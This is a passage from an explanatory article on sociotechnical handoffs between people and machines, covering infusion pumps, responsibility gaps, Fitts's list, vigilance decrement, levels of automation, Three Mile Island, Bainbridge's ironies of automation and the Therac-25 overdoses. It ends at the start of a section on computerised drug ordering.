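# Sociotechnical handoffs: how responsibility and values are lost when control passes between people and machines

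## What a handoff is and what can be lost in it

A handoff happens when a function passes from one part of a system to another. For example, software takes over from a clerk who sorted job applications, an autopilot disconnects and the crew fly by hand, or a nurse going off shift gives the ward to a colleague. The work continues in each case, but other things that came with it may be lost: somebody's duty to keep watch, the knowledge the job required, the blame when it goes wrong, and the unwritten purposes that the old way of working served. Writers on AI safety sometimes use the word more narrowly, for cases where people give AI systems a position of trust or the power to decide.

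A sociotechnical system consists of people, machines, rules and organisations that together perform a task. The term dates from the mid-twentieth century, when Eric Trist, Ken Bamforth and Fred Emery of the Tavistock Institute in London studied work in English coal mines. *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI* (Kudina and van de Poel, 2024) shows why it matters to consider the whole system, using the example of an algorithm that a government agency uses to look for welfare fraud. The algorithm's fairness depends partly on its code, but also on whether officials are free to depart from its advice, whether the agency cares more about catching fraud or sparing the innocent, and whether citizens can appeal to someone independent.

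A component is any part of such a system that acts, whether a person, a device, a program or an institution. A function is what the system or one of its components does, including how it does it. A nurse counting drops and a motor driving fluid down a tube therefore don't perform quite the same function, even if each delivers a litre in the same time.

### Replacement and transfer during operation

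In a replacement, someone decides at design time, before any particular task begins, that one kind of component will permanently do what another kind did. Deirdre Mulligan and Helen Nissenbaum were mainly concerned with this kind of handoff when they set out their model in *The Concept of Handoff as a Model for Ethical Analysis and Design* (2020). Engineers can swap a modular part without changing how the system performs, but Mulligan and Nissenbaum reject the assumption that the swap also leaves the system's ethics and politics unchanged. Goldenfein, Mulligan and Nissenbaum had already made this argument about autonomous vehicles in *Through the Handoff Lens* (2019), where they argued that designs that do the same job of driving can differ in how they affect a passenger's privacy, autonomy and responsibility.

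A transfer during operation happens mid-task and can go in either direction. When a driver switches on cruise control, the car takes over control of the speed, and when the driver brakes, the driver controls it again. A transfer in which a person resumes control from a machine is called a takeover. Replacements tend to create transfers. Once a hospital buys a machine to control a drip, for example, staff may have to take that control back.

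### A drip and an infusion pump

The simplest intravenous drip runs on gravity. A nurse hangs a bag of fluid above the patient, watches the drops fall through a small chamber and adjusts a clamp on the tube until the rate is right. If the prescription is 120 millilitres an hour and the tubing makes 20 drops to the millilitre, the right rate is 40 drops a minute, which the nurse counts against a watch. The clamp needs frequent adjustment, so the nurse has to come back and count again.

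An infusion pump uses a motor to deliver fluid at the rate a nurse enters. It sounds an alarm if it detects a blockage or reaches the end of the infusion. Control passes between the nurse and the pump at three points, and four questions are worth asking at each.

| Transfer point | Who acts? | Who has the information? | Who has the authority? | Who answers for the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital adopts the pump (replacement) | Managers and technicians | The maker knows the device; the nurses know the ward | The hospital | The hospital and the maker |
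| The nurse starts the pump (person to machine) | The nurse, then the pump | The nurse can see the patient; the pump measures only what its sensors reach | The prescriber sets the rate; the nurse can stop the pump | The nurse for the set-up; the hospital for the equipment |
| The pump sounds an alarm (machine to person) | The nurse | The alarm gives a type of fault; the nurse has to find the cause | The nurse, within the prescription | The nurse for the response; the hospital for staffing and alarm settings |

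Adopting infusion pumps brings real gains. In *A comparative analysis of intravenous infusion methods for low-resource environments* (Tomobi, Avoian and colleagues, 2024), 54 nurses, junior doctors and medical students set up drips by several methods. With a target of 120 millilitres an hour, drop counting produced an average of 125 and the pump an average of 117, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the standard deviation was 84 for drop counting and 8 for the pump, and this spread matters more than the average because each patient receives only one drip. The pump also took about two minutes to set up, compared with nearly four for drop counting.

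Hospital wards show a similar pattern. Lyons, Furniss and colleagues (2018), in *Errors and discrepancies in the administration of intravenous infusions*, had observers check 2,008 infusions at 16 English hospital trusts. They found errors in 21.5% of gravity drips and in 11.5% of infusions overall. They did not design the study to compare devices, so the size of the gap is uncertain. On this evidence, though, a hospital would be choosing badly if it kept having staff count drops because it feared handing control to a machine.

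The replacement also creates new work. *The effect of an IoT-based intelligent infusion monitoring system* (Tong, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports on two Chinese wards that fitted 99 automatic controllers to gravity drips. These devices are simpler than pumps, but they also regulate the flow and alert a nurse when something goes wrong. More infusions finished on time and complications fell, though other changes may explain part of this because there was no comparison ward. Each of the 44 nurses needed nine hours of training, and each device needed about ten minutes of inspection a day and an hour of calibration a month.

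Some of the new work a handoff creates is easy to neglect. "Smart" pumps check the rate a nurse enters against limits in a drug library that hospital staff have to maintain. Lyons and colleagues found that the library had no suitable entry for a third of the infusions on smart pumps, and that the error rate was about the same for smart pumps (10.3%) as for ordinary ones (10.8%).

When a nurse starts an infusion pump, the pump takes over the rate, but the nurse still has to check the arm. Fluid can leak out of the vein into the surrounding tissue, and *Toward Real-Time Detection of Intravenous Infiltration Using a Low-Cost Strain-Sensing Patch* describes how detection still relies on nurses looking at the site and feeling it from time to time. These checks matter more with a pump because it can keep pushing fluid in as pressure in the tissue rises, a danger that *Infants With Dorsal Hand Compartment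 Syndrome Due to Intravenous Infiltration* contrasts with a free-running drip. Counting drops also used to bring the nurse to the bedside, where a swollen arm is hard to miss. Because nobody listed looking at the arm as part of counting drops, nobody would notice that it was missing from the pump's specification.

When the alarm sounds, the task returns to the nurse. In the two Chinese wards, the controllers produced roughly 115,000 alerts, about three-quarters of them for blockages or wrong rates, which nurses took an average of 2.1 minutes each to deal with. That is quick, but it depends on nurses continuing to respond. In *Types and Frequency of Infusion Pump Alarms*, Waterson and Bedner (2019), who work for the pump maker Becton Dickinson, warn that people commonly become less responsive when there are too many alarms, an effect known as alarm fatigue.

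It is harder to deal with a failure when the machine gives no signal, because then no transfer happens. Lyons and colleagues describe a litre of saline with potassium that was due to run over twelve hours from 23:25. At 13:00 the next day, about 150 millilitres remained in the bag. The pump was unplugged and its battery was empty.

*Upper-Limb Compartment Syndrome Following Rapid Infusion Catheter Extravasation During Orthotopic Liver Transplantation* (Weinberg, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse case. During surgery, a patient received about 4.5 litres of blood and fluid through a line in an arm that lay under the drapes, and an unknown share of it leaked into the tissue of the arm. The records show no high-pressure alarm from the infuser, whose pressure limit was at its default setting. Abnormal blood results eventually led the team to look under the drapes, where they found a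 cool, dusky hand with no pulse. Emergency surgery saved the arm, and the patient recovered full movement. *Extravasation Injuries in Adults* cautions that pump alarms in general do not always detect the extra pressure from a leak, even at their lowest limit.

### Four senses of responsibility

The word "responsible" can describe several relations between a person and a bad outcome. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart distinguished them with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer analyses in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety because that was his job. He was responsible for the loss of the ship because his drinking led to it, although he blamed the winter storms. The courts held him responsible, and he was morally responsible for the deaths. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023)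 adapts Hart's scheme to AI systems. The scheme also applies to a drug pump. Suppose a pump with a flat battery stops delivering a vital drug, and the patient dies.

Porter and colleagues hold that a person or thing needs only to have been a cause of an outcome to be causally responsible for it. A cause here is a necessary part of some set of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome. The battery, the porter who unplugged the pump to move the bed, and the nurse who missed a check were all causally responsible in this sense.

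Role responsibility is the duty that goes with a job or position, such as a nurse's duty to check the drip or a technician's duty to test batteries. Porter and colleagues hold that a machine can have tasks but no moral or legal duties. By their criteria, a duty assigned to a person should be clear, suited to the context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. A duty to answer every alarm immediately is neither achievable nor free of conflict when two pumps sound together.

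Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm or be punished for it. In negligence, the most common basis for liability in English-speaking legal systems, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a harm within the scope of that duty. Moral responsibility means being an appropriate target of blame or praise. It requires control (the person could have acted otherwise) and knowledge (the person could reasonably have foreseen the result). Blame also requires that the person fell short of some duty or standard of care.

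Small changes to the story separate the four. If the battery gauge showed a full charge and the nurse checked it, the nurse had the duty and played a part in the death, yet deserves no blame. If a technician skipped the battery test on another pump, but it stayed plugged in all night, the technician failed in a duty but caused no harm. If the nurse was careless, the hospital may have to pay as the employer, even if its managers behaved well. Porter and colleagues list causation as a necessary condition of liability, while *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on modelling responsibility for safety-critical AI, notes that an actor can be vicariously responsible without having contributed to the harm. The two claims are compatible if harm caused by an employee can meet the causation condition for the employer's liability.

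### Three kinds of loss

Sometimes nobody ends up holding the responsibility. *What's my role?* lists three ways for role responsibility to fail: it can be unassigned, duplicated or not communicated. Charging the pump's battery could go wrong in any of these ways. The hospital may never have assigned the job, the ward and the technicians may both have it and rely on each other to do it, or a new nurse may have it and not know. In the transplant case, communication did fail. Four hours before the operation, staff had tried to place a line at the same spot in the same arm and stopped when the guidewire met resistance. They wrote this down but did not formally tell the operating team to avoid the site. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when harm follows and no person seems fairly to blame, although someone would have been if people had done the task.

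In other cases, the wrong person is held responsible. The nurse who was at another bed when the alarm sounded is the easiest person to see and, as Porter and colleagues say of front-line operators generally, often the easiest to sue. Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in that position a moral crumple zone. Because attention goes to the nurse's two minutes, whoever decided how many pumps one nurse should cover, or left the drug library incomplete, escapes responsibility.

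The third loss occurs when a handoff changes a value without anyone deciding to change it. A value here is something people want a system to respect while it does its job, such as safety, privacy, fairness or patient autonomy. *The Heart of the Matter* (Burton, Clayville and colleagues, 2019) defines patient autonomy as the ability to set the terms of one's encounter with medicine. A patient can ask the nurse at the bedside to slow a drip that stings, but if the nurse comes only when an alarm sounds, that conversation may not take place. Technology can also increase autonomy, as when a patient-controlled pump lets people in pain give themselves a dose within set limits. Fairness becomes an issue when a ward has fewer pumps than patients. Privacy is affected too, because the Chinese system, which the hospital bought to make infusions safer, also keeps a searchable history of each ward's alarms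 and how quickly its nurses respond.

Such a change can be hard to see when the official function stays the same. In *Algorithmic Transparency and Participation through the Handoff Lens*, Abdu, Chambers and colleagues (2024) studied the United States Census Bureau, which must legally keep people's answers confidential. For the 2020 census, the Bureau replaced its older methods, such as swapping records between households, with differential privacy, which adds random noise to the published figures. The function was still confidentiality, and the protection was arguably stronger. But the Bureau now also altered the population counts for census blocks, its smallest unit of geography, which it had previously published exactly as counted. Voting rights advocates, tribal leaders and local governments depend on accurate local counts. The Bureau published details of the new method and invited comment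 on it, but Abdu and colleagues found that outsiders had little part in the decisions about values behind the technical choices.

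## 1948–1983: Dividing tasks between people and machines

In the summer of 1950, ten psychologists led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University met to consider what people should do in the air traffic control system that the United States was planning. Their report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), listed six things that people did better than the machines of the day and five that machines did better than people. Engineers came to call this Fitts's list. It suggests that designers can simply break a job into tasks and give each one to whichever does it better, a person or a machine.

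### Fitts's list

People were better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from years of experience, reasoning from particular cases to a general rule, and exercising judgment. The eye, for example, can see a match flare 15 miles away on a dark night. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly and precisely, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, computing, and doing many things at once. In one experiment, pilots who had been blindfolded and disoriented took an average of 1.55 seconds to start correcting the aircraft after they saw their instruments, much longer than an autopilot would have taken.

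Fitts and colleagues warned that nobody could foresee what machines would be able to do, and machines have since caught up with people on several of the abilities the list credited to humans. But the report also describes a more lasting problem with the method. If the equipment does the routine work, someone has to watch it and take over when it breaks down, and Fitts and colleagues thought people were badly suited to this. Long inactivity makes them bored and inattentive. Even if an alarm alerts them, they can't make good decisions unless they understand the current traffic and what happened shortly before. A pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may also lose some skill at flying by hand.

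They therefore proposed reversing the roles, so that people do the active work and machines check them. Railways already worked this way, with staff keeping the trains moving and relying mainly on automatic equipment to prevent collisions.

They also found that new equipment had ended a form of training that nobody had listed among the old equipment's functions. With the older boards for tracking the progress of flights, assistants had learned the controller's job by working beside a controller. Most control centres had since installed new boards, and their layout prevented the assistant from seeing what the controller was doing. Assistants now learned little, and the government faced the prospect of opening special schools to train controllers.

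### Mackworth's clock

Evidence that people make poor monitors came from the Second World War. British airborne radar observers searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines missed more and more blips on their screens as a patrol went on, despite extensive training and an obvious motive to do well. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a book from the US National Academies, describes how the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

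Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a dial in regular steps and report the rare occasions when it made a double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half-hour and then declined more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. In later experiments with other tasks, at least half of the eventual loss usually happened within 15 minutes. According to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but that urging people to pay special attention had no effect.

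Researchers still disagree about what goes wrong. A watcher may become worse at telling signals from other events, which is a loss of sensitivity, or may start to demand stronger evidence before reporting anything, which is a stricter criterion. False alarms help to distinguish the two. The usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of real signals that the watcher reports, F is the share of other events that the watcher wrongly reports as signals, and z converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve. Suppose a watcher starts with H at 84% and F at 16%, which gives a d′ of 2. Later H drops to 69%. If F has also dropped, to 7%, d′ is still about 2, and the watcher has merely become more cautious. If F is still 16%, d′ has fallen to 1.5, and the watcher is worse at telling the two apart.

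The National Academies chapter attributes much of the decline to operators becoming more cautious about reporting signals, and finds real losses of sensitivity mainly in very demanding tasks. The 2025 review raises a third possibility, that people stop paying attention for a while. They then report fewer real signals and fewer false ones, which can look like a mixture of greater caution and lower sensitivity. The cause matters to designers because asking operators to report doubtful signals may help if they are too cautious, but not if they have stopped paying attention.

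The decline doesn't always occur. In experiments by Adams and colleagues, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed signals throughout. Someone whose performance stays steady over a shift may therefore still be an unreliable monitor.

### Scales of automation

Fitts's list assigns each task to either a person or a machine. By the 1970s, a person and a computer could share a single task, and engineers needed a way to describe how much of it the computer did. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which is about the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, proposed a ten-level scale. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) restated the scale roughly as follows.

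| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
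| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts without involving the person |

The step from level 5 to level 6 reverses the effect of doing nothing. A distracted operator who does not respond stops the action at level 5, where it needs approval, but lets it go ahead at level 6. From level 8 upwards, the operator may never find out that there was anything to object to.

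A single number can leave out much of how a system works, so Parasuraman and colleagues divided automation into four types: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In air traffic control, for instance, radar can gather the positions of aircraft and a program can predict that two of them will come too close, while a controller chooses which one should turn and a pilot turns it. Each type can have its own level of automation. Parasuraman and colleagues recommended that designers choose the levels by first considering the effects on people's workload, their awareness of the situation, their readiness to trust the machine too much and their loss of skill. Designers would then consider how reliable the automation was and how much harm a wrong action could do. Carmakers and regulators later adopted numbered levels for driving automation.

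### Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, operators overrode an automatic safety system and made an accident much worse. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, traces the accident to two maintenance workers in the basement. While trying to clear a clogged pipe, they accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor's main cooling circuit.

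The automatic controls shut down the reactor and, within seconds, started backup pumps, but two other faults undermined this response. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure, as designed, but it jammed open and cooling water drained out. The backup water supply was also blocked because workers had left valves closed after a test two days earlier.

The control room gave the operators poor information about these events. The relief valve's indicator light showed whether the valve had received the signal to open, not whether it was open, so it suggested that the valve had closed. The operators also had no direct reading of how much cooling water remained and had to infer it from the level in an auxiliary tank, which stayed full while the water drained away. In Elish's account, the automatic system received information about the water level that the operators didn't have.

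Surrounded by alarms, the operators concluded that there was too much water and shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of its core melted. No deaths were directly attributed to the accident.

The operators had the authority to overrule the automatic system but not the information to know when they should. Even so, most of the early blame fell on them. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline attributing the accident mainly to human error. The presidential commission found problems throughout the organisation and made better control-room design one of its central recommendations. But it also wrote near the start of its report that the equipment was good enough that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish regards the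 operators as a moral crumple zone.

The commission's view has some merit. If the operators had left the pumps running, the damage would probably have been far smaller, and the journalist Mike Gray later said that the plant would have saved itself. But "human failures" can also include decisions by managers and designers. The plant's managers had put off dealing with the pipe, which had been causing trouble for weeks, and had told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. The designers kept operators in the control room to handle unexpected events, but gave them instruments that made this one very hard to recognise.

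### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why operators so often end up in this position. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about factories and power plants where a computer controls a continuous process and a person is supposed to step in when something goes wrong.

Her argument starts with the designer, who may see the operator as unreliable and try to remove the operator from the system. But designers' own mistakes can be a major source of operating problems. Designers also leave the operator with whatever tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, which can be an arbitrary collection, with little thought given to supporting the person doing them. The operator is usually left to monitor the automatic system and to take over or call for help if it fails.

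Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few well-judged actions, while an inexperienced one overcorrects and makes the process swing around the target. After a long period of monitoring, a formerly experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one, and may be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from a clumsy correction. Operators also tend to take over when the process is already behaving oddly and controlling it requires more skill than usual.

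Operators also need knowledge, and Bainbridge distinguished two kinds. The first is a general understanding of how the plant behaves. People develop it by controlling the plant and seeing what happens, and it becomes harder to recall if they rarely use it. The early automated plants could rely on former manual operators who already had this understanding, but their successors would never have the chance to acquire it in the same way.

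The second kind is an understanding of what the process is doing now and what it will probably do next. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop this understanding. Someone who suddenly has to take over from a computer hasn't had this preparation, and must either act on very little information or take time to gather more, which may delay the response to the fault too long.

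Bainbridge thought the job of monitoring was impossible. Citing Mackworth, she wrote that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can replace the person watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

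The other problem would remain even if people never got bored. A computer may control a process because it can consider more factors than a person can, and do so faster. The person then can't check each decision as it happens, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the designers installed the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, it's unclear why human judgment should decide when the computer is wrong.

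The first claim goes further than Mackworth's results, which showed that people missed more signals, not that they became unable to watch. The second claim doesn't depend on those results, and it gets stronger as the machine improves.

Bainbridge also wrote that this work can be both very boring and very responsible, with no opportunity to keep up the skills that the responsibility requires. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present during the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual.

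### Bainbridge's remedies

Bainbridge's remedies depend partly on how quickly a failure develops. If shutting the process down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. If a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic and reliable. If engineers can't achieve that and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant. With slower failures, operators can gain time by using responses they have practised until they can do them without thinking, which requires frequent sessions on a realistic simulator. If operators have several minutes to work out what is happening, a manual shutdown may be good enough.

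To keep up their skills, operators could control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Where that is impractical, they need simulator training. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so the training should teach general strategies for solving problems rather than a set response to each fault. Bainbridge thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence that the instructions lack.

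She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. A controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault can hide it until it is too large to manage, so the system should report unusual corrections as well as unusual results. If a person has to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should reach them by a method and at a speed that the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. The person also needs to know which tasks the computer is handling and how.

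Bainbridge recognized that automation can help. She cited experiments in which manual control worked better for a single simple task, but an autopilot improved performance in a more complex cockpit simulator. In another study, pilots using an autopilot reported planning more when the aircraft itself had an emergency, presumably because they no longer had to fly it by hand. She argued that the savings from automation bring training costs, and that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training because their operators get the least practice.

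Sidney Dekker and David Woods made a broader objection in their 2002 paper *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"). They argued that Fitts's list and its successors treat the strengths of people and machines as fixed, as if a machine could take over one part of the work and leave the rest unchanged. They said that a new machine changes the work, and people develop new strengths and weaknesses in response. The flight boards that stopped assistants from learning are an early example.

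Parasuraman and colleagues had already accepted part of this, writing that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing it. They also criticised designers who automate whatever saves money and leave the operator to manage the rest, because improving each part separately doesn't usually produce the best whole (quoted on the engineering blog Kitchen Soap, 2013). The remaining disagreement is about whether a scale of how much the person and the machine each do is a useful guide when automation will change the work itself.

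### Does more automation make failures worse?

Bainbridge reported no experiment of her own, but her argument implies that more automation should improve performance while the machine works and worsen it when the machine fails. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* by combining the results of 18 experiments. They ranked systems by degree of automation, which is higher when a machine does more of a given type of work, or when it goes beyond gathering and analysing information to choosing and carrying out actions.

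The results largely supported the prediction. With more automation, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people had a weaker grasp of the situation and performed worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. These harms were most likely once the machine went from analysing information to choosing what to do.

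It's less clear that the effect occurs among professionals doing realistic work. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators in a simulator that reproduced a full nuclear plant control room and didn't find the predicted trade-offs. In an earlier exchange with the researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning had argued that the field relied too much on constrained, artificial tasks, and that models based on such tasks might not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

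Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who defended the effect, argued in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that features of the simulation, the measures and the results limited what anyone could conclude from the study. In their title, they grant that the degree of automation (DOA) had no effect in the simulator but deny that this was a fair test. A finding of no difference is hard to interpret anyway, because a study can miss a real effect, particularly if it has few participants.

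The two findings may be compatible. Nuclear operators train regularly on simulators, one of the remedies Bainbridge proposed, so a smaller penalty among them wouldn't count against her argument. Neither finding is much evidence about the long-term effects she described. Skills fade over months or years, and it takes decades for new operators to replace those who learned by hand, while a typical experiment lasts hours or days. The kind of failure also matters. In many experiments the automation stops or gives wrong advice, whereas at Three Mile Island the automatic pumps started correctly and the instruments misled the operators.

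The evidence is also mixed for people who supervise automation without professional training, such as drivers of partially automated cars. In their meta-analysis *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) note that some earlier studies found an unsuitable level of mental workload when the car did part of the driving, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some studies also found that drivers looked away from the road much more often.

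## 1985–2014: Radiation machines, drug orders and shift changes in hospitals

Hospitals, like the factories and power plants Bainbridge wrote about, were beginning to hand safety work to computers. Between June 1985 and January 1987, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed what happened, mainly from lawsuits and the files of US and Canadian regulators.

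### The Therac-25's missing interlocks

The Therac-25, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. For electron treatment, magnets spread a fairly weak beam over the area being treated. For X-rays, a beam with about 100 times the current struck a target, and a cone-shaped filter evened out and greatly weakened the resulting radiation. A turntable rotated the right equipment into the beam's path. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, nothing would weaken it before it reached the patient.

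An earlier model, the Therac-20, guarded against this with independent circuits and mechanical interlocks, devices that physically prevent a machine from running in an unsafe state. Its computer had been added for convenience, and the machine could work without it. AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer and relied on software for many of the checks that hardware had made.

AECL's March 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them and that software doesn't wear out. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without explaining the figure. One programmer had written the software over several years, starting from code for an even older model and borrowing some routines from the Therac-20. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently didn't know about the borrowed routines.

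After the accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, found that the Therac-20 had the same software error that had killed patients on the Therac-25. His centre's Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers whenever a new class of students started using it, then worked normally for months. The students made many typing mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways, and some of these corrections triggered the error. The machine's protective circuits had kept the beam off each time. The software's good record had therefore depended partly on the hardware, and AECL had reused the software in the Therac-25 without all of that hardware.

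### Malfunction 54

On 21 March 1986, a man came to the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler for an electron treatment of 180 rads to his upper back. (The rad is a unit of absorbed radiation, and a single treatment is typically about 200 rads.) The operator typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up and changed it to "e" for electron. The other values were correct, so she pressed the return key several times to keep them. AECL had added this shortcut because operators complained that entering a treatment plan took too long. The screen showed the settings as verified and the beam as ready, and she turned it on.

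The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". A sheet on the side of the machine described this as a "dose input 2" error, and none of the centre's manuals explained it further. An AECL technician later testified that it meant the dose had been either too high or too low. The screen showed a delivered dose of 6 units out of the 202 the operator had requested. It also showed a "treatment pause", the less serious of the machine's two kinds of stop. An operator could continue after a pause by pressing "P" for "proceed", and she did so.

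The patient had felt something like hot coffee on his back and was getting up to find help when the beam struck him again. The operator could neither see nor hear this, because the treatment room's video monitor was unplugged and its audio monitor was broken. She learned that something was wrong when he pounded on the door. Later simulations suggested that the man, who died five months after the accident, had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, over an area about a centimetre across. The display had shown a low dose because the radiation had saturated the chambers that measured it.

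Operators routinely pressed "P". The machine allowed this up to five times before requiring a full reset, and a therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that she had heard about "so many safety mechanisms" in training that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible. Like the operators at Three Mile Island, she had the authority to continue or stop, but her instruments were misleading.

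Three weeks later, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, got the same message and heard him moaning for help. The patient died on 1 May. The centre's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and worked with the operator until they could reproduce the malfunction. They needed practice because the malfunction occurred only when someone edited the prescription quickly.

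The cause was the way different parts of the program shared information. One part set the strength of the beam and another positioned the turntable. Once the operator had entered a type of treatment, the first part began setting a group of magnets, which took about eight seconds. It was supposed to keep checking for edits during that time, but it checked only while a marker in memory was on. The program switched the marker off after the first magnet, so it missed any later edit. The program then checked whether the operator had finished entering data, but the variable it used recorded only that the cursor had reached the bottom of the screen at some point, not that it was still there.

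If the operator went back, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom within those eight seconds, the turntable moved to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray settings. The screen showed the corrected prescription. An inexperienced operator would probably have been too slow to cause the accident. The AECL engineer who first tried to reproduce it after Hager's call was also too slow.

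### What AECL told the hospitals

Therac-25 machines had injured three people before the first accident at Tyler. The hospitals had asked AECL about these injuries, and its answers made the next accident harder to recognise.

| Accident | AECL's response |
|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | Told the hospital's physicist that the fault he was asking about was not possible |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | Suspected a faulty switch and modified it; warned users, but its letter to American clinics did not mention an injury |
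| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | Wrote that neither the machine nor an operator could have caused the injury, and that there were apparently no similar cases |
| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | Said an overdose was impossible and, by the physicist's account, that it knew of no others; suggested an electrical problem |
| Tyler, Texas, April 1986 | Reproduced the fault once Hager explained the timing; told all users to disable the cursor-up key |
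| Yakima, Washington, January 1987 | Found a second software fault and sent users instructions for avoiding it |

After changing the switch, AECL claimed that the machine was at least 100,000 times safer, although it admitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could only suspect what had caused the Hamilton accident. Yakima's physicist later cited this claim as one reason the hospital hadn't believed its first patient had received an overdose. Staff there had X-rayed the woman's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes on her skin.

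American law at the time required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries from medical devices. Users therefore heard about the accidents mostly from one another, and when they formed a group in 1986, everyone present complained about the lack of information. AECL's representative replied that the company did not wish to spread rumours. Even when AECL warned clinics about the cursor key, it told them to remove the key cap and tape over the contacts without explaining why. The FDA ordered the company to send a proper notice.

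Regulators had also asked for some of the right changes before anyone died at Tyler. In November 1985, Canada's radiation protection bureau told AECL to make dose-rate malfunctions end the treatment, so that an operator could no longer just press "P". AECL reduced the number of attempts allowed from five to three. The bureau and a consultant for the Hamilton clinic also wanted a separate device to check the turntable's position. AECL didn't install one until after the last accident.

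### The counter that returned to zero

The last accident had a different cause. In January 1987, an operator at Yakima had put the turntable in the position that shines an ordinary light on the patient for alignment. In this position, a mirror sits in the beam's path, and nothing measures the dose because no beam should come on. The operator then gave the "set" command, which should have moved the turntable into place for X-rays.

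While the program waited for the machine to be ready, it repeatedly ran a test and added one to a counter each time. Another part of the program checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter occupied a single byte of memory, which can hold numbers only up to 255, so on every 256th run it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator gave the command at exactly that moment, and the full beam came on with the turntable out of position. The patient, who should have received 86 rads, may have received 8,000 to 10,000. He already had terminal cancer, and he died in April from complications of the overdose.

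AECL corrected the error by having the program store a set number instead of counting. But the FDA now doubted that anyone could find all such errors. In February 1987, American and Canadian regulators had AECL advise clinics to stop routine treatment with the machine. That July, the final correction plan included a circuit that would shut off the beam after one excessive pulse, whatever the software did, and a separate sensor for the turntable. Operators could no longer continue after a problem with the dose.

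Leveson and Turner warn against blaming the accidents on any single cause, including the software. Nobody established which faults caused the first three, and coding errors of this kind are unusual. Leveson writes in *The Therac-25* (2017) that nearly all accidents involving software have come from flawed requirements, where the program met its specification but the specification was wrong. She also found that engineers were still replacing hardware interlocks with software, and that companies still blamed operators for failing to catch errors that the machine gave them no way to detect.

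### Computerised drug ordering

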